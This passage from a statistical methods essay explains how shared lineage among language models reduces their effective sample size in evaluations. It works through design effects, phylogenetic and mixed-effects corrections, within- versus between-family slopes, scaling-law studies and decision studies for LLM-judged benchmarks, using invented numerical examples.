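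### A limit that more models cannot raise

If every pair of models has the same correlation, all *n* models form one large family, and

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{1}{\rho + (1-\rho)/n} < \frac{1}{\rho}$$

for any positive ρ below 1. Adding models shrinks the second term in the denominator but not the first, so the effective number can approach 1/ρ and never exceed it.

| Correlation between every pair | 3 models | 12 models | 100 models | Limit |
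|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Each family can add only a limited amount to the effective number of models. In the invented example, testing more models from the same four families could never raise the effective number above 4/0.75, or about 5.3. Testing one model from an unrelated fifth family would raise it from 4.8 to 5.8.

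Biologists face the same limit when they estimate a trait of a common ancestor from living species. Ané (2008), in *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, assumed that a trait drifts at random along each branch of the family tree, so two species are correlated in proportion to the history they share. A tree of 25 plant species had an effective number of 5.54 for estimating the flower size of their common ancestor. A separate tree of 49 mammal species had an effective number of 6.11.

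Ané proved that the effective number cannot exceed *kT*/*t*, where *k* is the number of branches that leave the root of the tree, *t* is the length of the shortest of them, and *T* is the distance from the root to the living species. The living species inherit the ancestor's trait only through those *k* branches, so measuring every species reveals no more about the ancestor than measuring the trait once on each branch, at a distance *t* from the root. The four invented families correspond to a tree with four main branches, each of length 0.75*T*, and the formula gives the same limit of 5.3.

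### Unanimous results from related models

Dependence also weakens the evidence from models that all agree. The 17% limit on exceptions for the 16 models in Agent-SafetyBench, none of which scored above 60% for safety, assumed independent draws. Suppose instead that the 16 came from five families whose members always behave alike. (This grouping is invented.) The study would then contain only five independent observations, and the bound would be

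$$1 - 0.05^{1/5} = 45\%$$

A sign test would be weaker too. Its lowest possible two-sided *p*-value would rise from 0.00003 to 0.063.

Related models usually resemble each other without being identical. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which discusses prompts written from shared templates, any positive correlation within groups makes a result with no exceptions more likely. The paper adds that using an effective sample size in a formula for independent observations gives only an approximation.

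The approximation can be fairly good. Suppose 12 models in four families of three all show some behaviour, and the correlation within families is 0.75. An effective number of 4.8 gives an upper limit of 46% on the share of models that are exceptions. A beta-binomial calculation, which lets that share vary from family to family, gives 43%. Treating the 12 models as independent gives 22%.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

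Researchers have measured the effective number of models in panels that vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer.

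The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the effective number of votes was

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 2.31. At that correlation, no number of judges could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%.

Kohli also simulated judges that made the same kinds of mistakes as the real ones, but independently of each other. Their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, which is 22.0 percentage points higher than the real panel's accuracy. All nine real judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them.

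The simulation accounted for the difficulty of each sentence pair, but it measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. So when a pair is easy for people but confuses language models, the errors the judges share on it count as dependence between them. The 22-point gap measures how far the panel fell short of this standard of independence, but it doesn't identify the cause.

Sharing a developer explained little of the correlation between judges. The two pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, seven judges remained, but the effective number fell to 1.93, not the seven that a researcher would get by assuming that families are independent.

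People appeared more independent, with an effective number of 5.79. On two similar sets of sentences, the figures were 4.78 and 4.03 for people and 2.35 and 2.48 for the models. But Kohli calculated the human figures by drawing ten labels at random from the pool for each pair of sentences, without tracking who gave them. This removes any habits that particular people share across sentences, so the effective number for a real panel of ten people could be lower.

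In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026) found an even lower effective number for five small, locally run models. The models voted on whether each of 63,529 Linux packages was relevant to cryptography. The variance in the number of "yes" votes per package was 3.1 times what it would have been if the votes were independent, which gives an effective number of 1.6.

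Hirsch and colleagues interpret this as substantial shared bias or consensus. However, they measured the correlation between votes, not between errors. Five perfect models would always agree on which packages are relevant, so this method would count them as one model. The figure of 1.6 therefore reflects both correct agreement and shared mistakes.

### Why 2.18 is not the effective number for a claim about models

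The effective number of models depends on the quantity being estimated. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (2015) makes this point for species. It describes one definition as the number of independent values that would estimate a mean equally well, then looks for other definitions to suit other purposes. When Ané allowed for a sudden change in flower size in one group of parasitic plants, her 25 plants had an effective number of 3.98 for estimating the common ancestor's flower size and 2.72 for estimating the size of the change.

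Kohli's figure of 2.18 describes how the same nine judges vote on different sentences. Kohli calculates the correlation between two judges from 1,000 results for each. The interval from 2.07 to 2.31 accounts for the choice of sentences from the same source but, as Kohli acknowledges, not for the choice of judges.

To make a claim about the average effect of an instruction, a researcher needs to know how the models' effects are correlated, but each model has only one true effect. In *Design-based, model-based, and model-assisted approach for sampling and inference*, a textbook chapter on spatial sampling, Brus explains that nobody can tell from two soil measurements taken 20 centimetres apart whether they are correlated, because a correlation requires two series of numbers and a random process that produces them. Similarly, the effects in two related models cannot show how strongly effects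 correlate between related models, so a researcher has to compare related models in many families.

Models can share errors without responding alike, or respond alike without sharing errors, so the effective number of 2.18 could be too high or too low for a claim about effects. For such a claim, the nine judges might count as nine models or as little more than one.

### Is similarity harmless if the whole population is similar?

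A critic could object that correcting for dependence unfairly reduces the effective number of models in an accurate sample. If most available models come from a few families and resemble one another, a study of similar models reflects the market.

The objection is right for random draws from a defined list. Imagine a catalogue of 120 models from 40 families of three. The effects have a standard deviation of 12 points across the catalogue and a correlation of 0.75 within families, and the sampling error is 5 points per model. (These numbers are invented.) If a researcher draws 12 models at random, the standard error for the catalogue's average is

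$$\sqrt{\left(1 - \frac{12}{120}\right)\frac{12^2}{12} + \frac{5^2}{12}} = 3.6$$

There is no design effect, although many models in the catalogue are related. The random draw would typically include models from about 11 of the 40 families. If the researcher instead drew four families at random and tested all three models in each, the standard error would be about 5.4, because the draw would select families rather than individual models.

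Brus showed this by simulation. Brus first drew pairs of points at random from a single map with strong spatial patterns, and the values at the paired points were uncorrelated over 1,000 draws. Brus then fixed two points ten metres apart and simulated 1,000 maps, and the values at those points were correlated. The independence in the first simulation therefore came from drawing the points at random rather than from the map.

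Brus notes that some researchers have disagreed in published work on spatial statistics, and argues that they confuse the average of the listed population with the average of the process that produced it. An effective sample size is correct only for the process average, which is the relevant one for a claim about language models in general.

The objection fails if the researcher picked four families because they were easy to access. The families weren't drawn at random, so the claim depends on their being exchangeable with the others. If they are, the effective number is 4.8. Otherwise, the estimate may also be biased, which no design effect can correct. For example, developers that offer easy access might also be the ones that train their models to check answers without being told, in which case the instruction would help the tested models less than the rest.

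Nor does the objection help with models built differently from those on the list, because a random draw supports claims only about the list.

### What all current models have in common

The same problem remains even if a researcher tests every model in existence. Suppose all existing models share some influence on the effect of an instruction, such as common training text or a common design:

$$\theta_m = \mu + c + v_m$$

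Here μ is the average effect over all the ways in which developers could build models, *c* is the departure from it that all existing models share, and $v_m$ is specific to model *m*. If $\tau_c^2$ and $\tau_v^2$ are the variances of the two departures, and the model-specific departures are independent, the variance of the average as an estimate of μ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{\theta}) = \tau_c^2 + \frac{\tau_v^2}{n}$$

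Testing more models shrinks the second term but not the first. Cadahia Delgado derives the same kind of lower bound for price experiments in which one economic shock affects every region.

The shared influence also does not affect the spread of the results, because it moves every effect by the same amount and estimates of τ depend only on differences between effects. Suppose $\tau_c$ and $\tau_v$ are both 8.5 points, which combine to give the hypothetical τ of 12. A researcher who tested 1,000 models would see a standard deviation of 8.5 and report a margin of error of about half a point. The actual margin of error for the average as an estimate of μ would be about 17 points.

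The half-point margin is correct for a claim about models that share the same influence, since *c* is then part of the quantity being estimated, but it is wrong for a claim meant to cover language models built in any way.

Statistical adjustment cannot identify the source of an influence that all the tested models share. If every model learned from web text, a predictor for "trained on web text" equals 1 in every row of the data, just as the intercept term does, so a regression cannot estimate their effects separately. Biologists have a similar problem with the genetic code. Nearly all known organisms inherited the same code from a common ancestor, so sequencing another thousand species would not show whether life has to use it.

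Adding models can still help answer other questions. Ané showed that estimates of how two traits change together keep improving as biologists add species, even when the estimate of the ancestor does not, because each pair of close relatives provides new evidence about the changes. Researchers could similarly add models to learn whether those that write longer answers gain more from the instruction.

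To find out whether shared training text causes the gain, researchers could train two sets of small models that differ only in whether the training text includes examples of people checking their work. If the instruction helped only the models trained on such examples, the examples would be a cause of the gain, at least in models of that size.

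## How can an analysis allow for shared lineage?

Calculating a design effect requires the correlation between related models, which researchers seldom know. But they often know which models belong to the same family, and several methods use this information to estimate from the data how similar related models are. These methods can give opposite answers when applied to the same results.

### One value per family

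The simplest method averages the effects within each family and then analyses the family averages. In the invented example, 12 models come from four families of three, with a correlation of 0.75 within families. The variance of one family's average is

$$\frac{\tau^2(1+2\rho)}{3} + \frac{s^2}{3} = \frac{144 \times 2.5}{3} + \frac{25}{3} = 128$$

so its standard deviation is 11.3 points, and the average of four families has a standard error of 11.3/√4, or 5.66. With 3 degrees of freedom, the interval runs from about −8 to 28 points, the same as with the design effect. But here the researcher doesn't need to know ρ, because the spread of the four averages already reflects it.

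Averaging within each family first can change the estimate when families differ in size. Suppose the instruction adds 4 points in each of nine related models and 16 points in each of three unrelated ones. The average gain is 7 points across the twelve models but 13 points across the four families, so a researcher has to decide which average the claim is about. Averaging within families also discards differences between their members, such as those between small and large models.

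The method also assumes that the families are independent. They may not be, because developers often train on similar data, as *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out. Averaging within families does not correct for dependence between them.

### Random effects for developers, families and models

A mixed-effects analysis can represent several levels of relationship at once. For model *m* in family *f* from developer *d*, the true effect is

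$$\theta_{dfm} = \mu + a_d + b_{df} + u_{dfm}$$

where the three random terms have variances $\sigma_d^2$, $\sigma_f^2$ and $\sigma_m^2$. The correlation between two models in one family is then $(\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_f^2)/\tau^2$, where τ² is the sum of the three variances. For two models from the same developer but different families, it is $\sigma_d^2/\tau^2$. Kim and colleagues found that models share more errors if they have the same developer or the same base architecture, which is a reason to consider more than one level.

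Suppose the four invented families come from two developers, and the variances are 36, 72 and 36. The correlation is still 0.75 within families, and it is 0.25 between families from one developer. The standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{36}{2} + \frac{72}{4} + \frac{36}{12} + \frac{25}{12}} = 6.4$$

Two developers leave only 1 degree of freedom, so the multiplier is 12.7. The interval runs from about −71 to 91 points, so the data are nearly useless for a claim about new developers. For a claim about new families from these same two developers, the interval is about −11 to 31 points.

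In a regression on individual answers, each of these terms has to be a random slope on the treatment, because random intercepts cancel out of the estimated effect.

In *Computational Typology*, the linguist Jäger (2026) describes two weaknesses of family effects. They treat every pair of languages in a family as equally close, so Spanish is treated as being as close to Greek as to Portuguese. They also assume the same degree of resemblance in every family, although the Mongolic languages began to diverge 700 to 800 years ago and the Afro-Asiatic ones more than 10,000 years ago. Family effects have the same problem when applied to language models, because a model and its quantized copy may be nearly identical, while two sizes from the same family may share only training data.

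The levels may not nest neatly either. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has Meta's weights and DeepSeek's teacher, so it belongs to two groups. A multiple-membership analysis can give it a share of each group's effect:

$$\theta_m = \mu + \sum_k w_{mk}\,b_k + u_m, \qquad \sum_k w_{mk} = 1$$

The researcher has to choose the weights $w_{mk}$, but nobody knows in advance whether a distilled model's response to an instruction depends more on its initial parameters or on its teacher.

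### Clustering by family

Cluster-robust standard errors leave the estimate alone and change only its margin of error. For a simple average over *n* models, the researcher adds up the deviations from the average within each family, squares each family's total, and calculates

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_f\left(\sum_{m \in f}(\hat{\theta}_m - \bar{\theta})\right)^2}$$

If relatives deviate in the same direction, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. The formula allows any pattern of correlation inside a family, so the researcher doesn't have to specify one. It assumes many families, with no correlation between them.

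With four equal families, the squared standard error from this formula averages only three quarters of the true variance. Software usually corrects for this, but a reliable margin of error also needs the adjustments for few units. If the wild cluster bootstrap treats each of the four families as one unit, its *p*-value cannot fall below 2/16, or 0.125.

Clustering helps only if the clusters match the claim. *Not What, But How* clustered its three models' responses by Reddit post, because some posts tend to get a given kind of response from every model. That suits a comparison of those three models across many posts, but it doesn't account for how results might vary with a different choice of models. A brief search found no study that clustered its standard errors by model family.

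### Leaving out one family at a time

A researcher can also test directly whether results extend to a new family by fitting the analysis without one family, predicting that family's results, and repeating this for every family.

Leaving out one model at a time is an easier test than leaving out a whole family, because the model's relatives stay in the data. In the invented example, predicting a model's true effect from its two siblings' measured effects gives a typical error of about 8 points, while predicting it from the other three families gives about 14 points. The larger error is the relevant one if the claim covers new families.

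When Yax and colleagues predicted benchmark scores from the distances between models, they left out whole families because scores within a family can be highly correlated. Their regression had 15 parameters and about 100 models as data, so it could easily have overfitted to particular families.

Leaving out one family at a time gives only as many tests as there are families, and prediction errors from four families are a poor guide to the error on a fifth. The method also depends on the family labels. If one family was trained on another's outputs, leaving out only one of them lets information leak into the test.

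### A correlation that changes sign

Lineage can affect the direction of a result as well as its precision. Suppose a researcher measures capability and safety in nine models from three families. (These numbers are invented.)

| Family | Capability scores | Safety scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |

Across all nine models, the correlation between capability and safety is 0.8, with a *p*-value of about 0.01 if the models are independent. But within every family the correlation is −1, so more capable models are always less safe than others in their family.

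The pooled correlation combines the correlation between family averages, $r_B$, with the correlation between deviations from those averages, $r_W$:

$$r = r_B\sqrt{B_xB_y} + r_W\sqrt{(1-B_x)(1-B_y)}$$

Here $B_x$ and $B_y$ are the shares of the variation in capability and safety, respectively, that lie between families. Both are 0.9 in this example, so the pooled correlation is 1 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.8. It is positive despite the perfect negative correlation within families because most of the variation lies between them.

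| Analysis | Change in safety per point of capability |
|---|---:|
| All nine models treated as independent | +0.8 |
| Standard errors clustered by family | +0.8 |
| One average per family | +1 |
| Separate intercept for each family | −1 |
| Pooled analysis, leaving out one family at a time | +0.54 to +0.86 |

Clustering makes the misleading result look more certain. It reduces the standard error of the pooled slope from 0.23 to 0.07, or to about 0.10 with the usual corrections. This happens because the deviations within each family nearly cancel, and three families are too few for the method to work. Leaving out one family at a time does not reveal the reversal either, because the remaining families still follow the same overall trend.

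A better analysis estimates both slopes:

$$y_{fm} = \alpha + \beta_B\,\bar{x}_f + \beta_W\,(x_{fm} - \bar{x}_f) + b_f + e_{fm}$$

where *x* is capability, *y* is safety and $\bar{x}_f$ is the family's average capability. In the example, $\beta_B$ is +1 and $\beta_W$ is −1. The between-family slope describes how developers' product lines differ, and only three points support it. The within-family slope compares models that have more in common, so it is usually a better guide to what happens when a developer makes a more capable model of the same kind. It is still not proof of cause, because larger models in a family may also get different training.

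### A covariance matrix from lineage

Biologists faced this problem when comparing traits across species. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985), Joseph Felsenstein pointed out that species inherit traits from common ancestors, so they are not independent observations. In his worst case, 40 species form two groups of 20 close relatives. A trend across all 40 may then reflect little more than one difference between the two groups.

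Felsenstein's solution was to analyse differences instead of species. If traits drift at random along the branches of the family tree, the difference between two sister species depends only on what has happened since they split. Dividing the difference by the square root of the total branch length puts all such differences on the same scale:

$$\frac{x_i - x_j}{\sqrt{v_i + v_j}}$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the lengths of the two branches. The researcher then replaces the pair with an estimate of their common ancestor and continues down the tree. A tree of *n* species gives *n* − 1 independent differences, called contrasts.

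Generalised least squares gives the same slope in one step and can also handle relationships that are not a simple tree. The researcher puts the expected covariances between species, or between models, into a matrix *C* and calculates

$$\hat{\beta} = (X^\top C^{-1}X)^{-1}X^\top C^{-1}y, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat{\beta}) = \sigma^2(X^\top C^{-1}X)^{-1}$$

where *y* holds the outcomes, *X* holds the predictors and a column of ones, and σ² sets the overall scale of the variance. Without other predictors, this gives the weighted average with the highest effective number of models. If *C* has equal entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, it reduces to ordinary regression.

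Relatives may resemble each other less than the tree implies. Pagel's λ allows for this by multiplying every covariance between different species by the same number, as *Generating the Unheard* (2026) sets out in a study that reconstructs ancestral sounds:

$$C_{ij}^{\lambda} = \begin{cases} \lambda \times \text{history shared by } i \text{ and } j, & i \ne j \\ \text{distance from the root to } i, & i = j \end{cases}$$

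If λ is 1, the species resemble each other as much as random drift along the tree would make them, and if it is 0, they are independent. Researchers usually estimate λ from the data by maximum likelihood.

Suppose that, among the nine models in the invented correlation, those in the same family share 0.75 of their history and those in different families share none. The estimated slope is 0.8 if λ is 0, 0.38 if λ is two thirds, and −0.05 if λ is 1. A careful lineage correction could therefore lead a researcher to conclude that capability and safety are unrelated. This happens because the regression has only one slope, which averages the opposite slopes within and between families. A researcher who uses a covariance matrix still needs to estimate the two slopes separately.

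#### How linguists handle related languages

Linguists also need to separate general patterns from inheritance. Jäger examined whether languages that use prefixes also tend to have prepositions, as in "in the house", rather than postpositions, which follow the noun. Among 422 languages, 92% of the strongly prefixing ones had prepositions, compared with 21% of the strongly suffixing ones.

Jäger compared three statistical models of these data. Adding family effects to a model that treated languages as independent improved it by a log Bayes factor of about 170, meaning the data were roughly 10⁷⁴ times as probable under the model with families. Adding a family tree improved the log Bayes factor by a further 27. The tree also narrowed the interval for the correlation within families, which had run from −0.67 to 0.98 with family effects alone. The new estimate was 0.35, with an interval from 0.07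 to 0.62.

As in the invented example, two traits are correlated in a second comparison: languages with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds. The pooled correlation across 1,182 languages was 0.39, but it was 0.58 between families and about −0.07 within them. Once Jäger included the languages' family tree in the analysis, changes in the two traits showed no clear correlation. He concludes that something else, probably connected to geography, produced the pattern between families.

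Jäger's analysis does not assume unlimited drift. A trait can wander but feels a steady pull towards an average, so the covariance between two languages falls with the length of the path between them:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_i, x_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\alpha}e^{-\alpha t_{ij}}$$

where α is the strength of the pull and $t_{ij}$ is the length of the path. This might suit language models better than drift, since later training towards common goals could gradually erase what a model inherited.

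#### What is harder with language models

A brief search of preprints found no phylogenetic regression on language models, though a fuller search might find one. The closest work it found is *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, which predicts whether a model will answer a given question correctly. Its method penalizes large differences between the estimated characteristics of related models, which has much the same effect as assuming that those characteristics covary.

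In one set of tests, the predictions ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 62% to 63% of the time, whether the penalty's strength was 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻³. The paper takes this stability as a sign that lineage gives robust guidance, but it could equally mean that the penalty made little difference in that range. Either way, predicting scores differs from estimating an effect and its margin of error.

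Lineage is often undisclosed, so a researcher may not know what to put into *C*. Historical linguists have a similar difficulty with the Pama-Nyungan languages of Australia, the case study in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022). *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021) dealt with this difficulty by repeating a correlation test on 1,000 likely family trees. A researcher could likewise repeat an analysis using several plausible histories of the tested models. If the true history resembles at least one of these, the spread of the results would show how much the conclusion depends on the undisclosed lineage.

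Several parents per model are less of an obstacle, because the formula requires only a covariance matrix, not a tree. In the earlier merging example, E was an equal merge of two fine-tuned models, C and D, and its effect was exactly the average of theirs. E therefore adds no information once C and D are in the data, and the formula fails because the covariance matrix of the three effects has no inverse. The researcher can leave E out or, if merging does not average effects exactly, add some variance specific to E.

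Having few families is harder to overcome. How much relatives resemble one another has to be estimated from the data, and the six families in the moral role-play study provided almost no information about this for susceptibility. An estimate of λ from so few families would be just as uncertain, so it makes sense to report results for several values of λ.

Inferring the tree from the models' behaviour can make the analysis circular. Suppose a researcher groups models by how often they refuse requests, then uses those groups to correct a study of refusals. Unrelated models that happen to refuse at similar rates would count as relatives, and the correction could remove the pattern under study. Jäger avoided this by building his tree of languages from word lists for 105 basic concepts, not from the grammatical features or sound inventories he was comparing. Yax and colleagues took a similar precaution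 by measuring distances between models on texts other than the benchmarks whose scores they predicted, although both included maths.

Jäger's tree was imperfect. Only 59 of the 84 accepted families with at least four languages in the tree appeared as single branches. He therefore kept the family effects in the analysis alongside the tree. The same approach would also suit language models whose histories are partly known.

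### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmarks described as measuring safety mostly measure general capability. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Their main analysis covered 26 chat models, all now old, including eight sizes of Qwen1.5.

They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score per model, using the direction in which the models' results varied most. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark across the models. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. For resistance to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, it was −0.67. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks often track capability.

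These correlations pool models across families, so in principle they could hide a reversal like the one in the invented data. The published capability scores make it possible to check. The 26 models form eight families by name, and about 40% of the variation in their capability ranks lies between families, compared with 90% in the invented example. If more capable models within families did not tend to score higher on safety, $r_W$ would be zero or negative, and the pooled correlation could be at most

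$$\sqrt{B_x} = \sqrt{0.395} = 0.63$$

In these data, the correlations for ETHICS and TruthfulQA exceed this limit, so the relationship within families must also be positive on balance. But the Qwen models supply nearly two fifths of the within-family variation in capability ranks, so the relationship could be much weaker in other families. The correlation for Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences, is 0.62, just below the limit, so the relationship within families may or may not be positive on balance.

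Low correlations need more caution. Ren and colleagues count anything below 0.4 as low and conclude that the bias benchmarks they evaluated are generally not prone to safetywashing. But if 40% of the variation in both capability and safety scores lay between families, the pooled correlation could be only about 0.2 even when the two scores were perfectly positively correlated within every family, provided the family averages were perfectly negatively correlated. A developer could then raise its safety score by building a larger model, even though the benchmark appeared unrelated to capability.

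Slopes within model families bear more directly than pooled correlations on the paper's warning that a developer can improve some safety scores by scaling up. The 26 models include enough families with several sizes to estimate these slopes roughly.

### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law predicts a model's performance from the resources that went into training it. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted such laws to 77 existing base models from 21 families instead of training new ones. They connect computing power to performance in two steps:

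$$S_m \approx \theta_f\log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(E_m) \approx \beta^\top S_m + \alpha$$

Here $C_m$ is the computing power used to train model *m*, $S_m$ is a short list of its capability scores, and $E_m$ is its error rate on a further task. Each family has its own slope $\theta_f$ and intercept $\nu_f$ relating computing power to capability. The relation between capability and error rate has no family term, so two equally capable models should perform equally well on the further task, regardless of family.

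Within families, computing power explained more than 90% of the variation in the main capability score. Leaving the family term out of the other step is a stronger assumption. In the invented data, an equation of this form would fit one rising line through all nine models, even though the trend declines within every family. Adding family terms and checking whether predictions improve would test the assumption for each task.

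Ruan and colleagues tested their equations by fitting them to 47 models trained with no more computing power than Llama-2-7B, then predicting the performance of 30 models that had used more. They report accurate predictions for several tasks, including some on which performance had seemed to jump unpredictably with size. This is good evidence that the equations extend to larger models, but weaker evidence that they extend to new families, because the models used for fitting included a smaller version of the larger Llama-2 models.

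They also predicted the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before answering. They fitted one curve to results with the technique and one to results without it, and took the gap between the curves as the predicted gain. The method predicts the same gain for any two models with the same capability scores, so it leaves out differences between model families in how they respond to a treatment.

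### Sloth

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, object that separate slopes for every family are hard to estimate when most families have only a few models. Their equation gives each family its own starting level but the same slopes. For skill *k* in family *f*,

$$\theta_{fk} = \alpha_{fk} + \beta_{k1}\log s + \beta_{k2}\log t + \beta_{k3}\log s\,\log t$$

where *s* is the number of parameters and *t* is the amount of training text. A small number of skills, such as reasoning, then determine performance on all the benchmarks. One model is enough to estimate a family's starting level, whereas a separate slope needs at least two.

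Sloth could fit the invented correlation if it treated capability and safety as two skills, with capability rising and safety falling as models grow. It would fail if the slopes differed between families, because it assumes they are the same.

The Sloth paper tested its method by leaving out one model family at a time. When it tested a base model's family, it also removed the instruction-tuned version from the training data, and the reverse. But the main comparison kept the smallest model of the tested family in the training data, so it tested whether Sloth could predict the performance of larger models in a family it already had data on. The paper acknowledges that Sloth usually needs data from at least one model in the family of interest. A version with one starting level for all families predicted some benchmarks about as well, and only that version can be applied directly to an unseen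 family.

Maia Polo and colleagues treat each family's starting level as a fixed effect, a separate number to estimate. Treating the levels as random effects would also let Sloth make predictions for an unseen family, with an interval wide enough to cover the differences between families. Their data include 30 families, enough to estimate those differences fairly well if the families are independent.

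## How many models, and which, should a study test?

A researcher who can guess τ and the noise in each measurement can also use the standard-error formulas before a study begins, to work out whether to spend the budget on more prompts, more models or more families.

### More prompts, more models or more families

When *M* unrelated models each answer *k* prompts of their own, the variance of the average effect is

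$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{\theta}) = \frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/k}{M}$$

Here σ² is the prompt variance, meaning how much the measured effect varies between prompts within a model. In the invented example, τ² is 144 and σ²/*k* is 25. Doubling the number of prompts halves only the 25, while doubling the number of models halves the whole variance.

| Design | Standard error, in points | 95% margin of error, in points |
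|---|---:|---:|
| 12 unrelated models | 3.75 | 8.3 |
| The same 12 models, twice the prompts | 3.61 | 7.9 |
| 24 unrelated models | 2.65 | 5.5 |
| Four families of three, ρ = 0.75 | 5.66 | 18.0 |
| Four families of six | 5.4 | 17.3 |
| Eight families of three | 4.0 | 9.5 |

The last two designs both test 24 models, but only the one that adds new families helps much. It lowers the standard error and raises the degrees of freedom from 3 to 7, so the margin of error falls by almost half.

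The same reasoning gives a minimum number of models. If the true average effect is 10 points, a researcher who wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result needs about 16 unrelated models, or about 12 families of three (36 models).

A researcher who wants to estimate the average effect should therefore usually test one model per family. With the invented numbers, testing a second model from the same family is better only if starting on a new family adds more than about 3.5 times the cost of testing one model. But a study with one model per family cannot estimate ρ, so it makes sense to test two or more models in some families.

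### How many prompts should each model answer?

Every new model has a fixed cost, *C*, such as the work of setting it up and checking that the scoring program can read its answers. Each prompt then costs *c*. A budget of *B* pays for *B*/(*C* + *kc*) models, so the variance becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{\theta}) = \frac{(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/k)(C + kc)}{B} = \frac{\tau^2C + \sigma^2c + \tau^2ck + \sigma^2C/k}{B}$$

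Only the last two terms in the numerator depend on *k*. One rises with *k* and the other falls, and their sum is lowest when they are equal:

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c} \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}}$$

Suppose adding a model costs as much as running 50 prompts, and τ is 12. Suppose also that the prompt variance is 5,000, which is roughly what it would be if accuracy were near 50% and a model's answers with and without the instruction were unrelated. The best number of prompts per model is then about 42.

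If the prompt variance is 5,000, each of the 12 invented models answered 200 prompts, since 5,000/200 = 25. Testing all 12 cost the same as 3,000 prompts. The table compares ways to spend that budget, and its last column assumes an estimated τ of 12.

| Design | Standard error of the average | Sampling error in each model | 95% interval for τ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 models, 200 prompts each | 3.75 | 5.0 | 7.7 to 21.5 |
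| 20 models, 100 prompts each | 3.11 | 7.1 | 7.9 to 19.1 |
| 32 models, 42 prompts each | 2.87 | 10.9 | 7.1 to 18.6 |

The design with 32 models gives the best estimate of the average, but it measures each model poorly and estimates τ no better than the design with 20. A researcher who also wants to report results for individual models would do better with 20 models and 100 prompts each.

The formula requires a guess at τ, which researchers may not have. The best number of prompts would be 83 if τ were 6, and 21 if τ were 24. A rough guess is good enough because the standard error changes slowly near the optimum. Using 100 prompts instead of 42 raised the standard error by less than a tenth.

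The calculation also assumes that each model gets its own prompts. If all the models answer the same *k* prompts, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{\theta}) = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{mp}^2}{Mk}$$

where $\sigma_p^2$ is the part of the prompt variance that all models share and $\sigma_{mp}^2$ is the rest. More models do not reduce the middle term. If just 500 of the 5,000 were shared, giving all 32 models the same 42 prompts would raise the standard error from 2.87 to 4.4. A study with few prompts per model should therefore draw a different set for each one.

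### Decision studies

That last formula is a small example of a decision study, a method from generalizability theory. Researchers in educational testing developed the theory to separate the sources of variation in a score, such as the candidate, the question and the examiner. They call what they want to measure the "object of measurement" and each sampled source of variation a "facet".

The method starts with a generalizability study, which estimates the variance from each facet and from their interactions, usually in a pilot where every examiner marks every candidate's answer to every question. A decision study then divides each variance by the number of questions or examiners in a proposed design to estimate how precise that design would be before anyone runs it.

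#### Systems as the object, with judges, items and runs sampled

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied this method to benchmarks on which one language model, the judge, scores another's answers. The objects of measurement were 42 systems. Anand sampled judges, items and repeated runs, and predicted the error variance of a system's score as

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{1}{n_j}\left(\sigma_{sj}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{sij}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n_r}{n_i}\right) + \frac{\sigma_{si}^2}{n_i}$$

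for $n_i$ items, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ runs. The term $\sigma_{sj}^2$ measures how far judges disagree about which systems are better. Reliability is the variance between systems, $\sigma_s^2$, divided by $\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\delta^2$.

Adding items does not shrink the judge term, so the reliability of a study with one judge cannot exceed $\sigma_s^2/(\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2)$. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, this maximum was 0.798 when estimated from a panel of six current judges. Reaching the conventional target of 0.8 with 30 items and three runs would take five judges. When the panel gained three more judges, including an old model and a deliberately weak one, the one-judge maximum fell to 0.600 and the number of judges needed rose to 25. Differences between systems made up 4.5% of the variance in the larger panel's scores.

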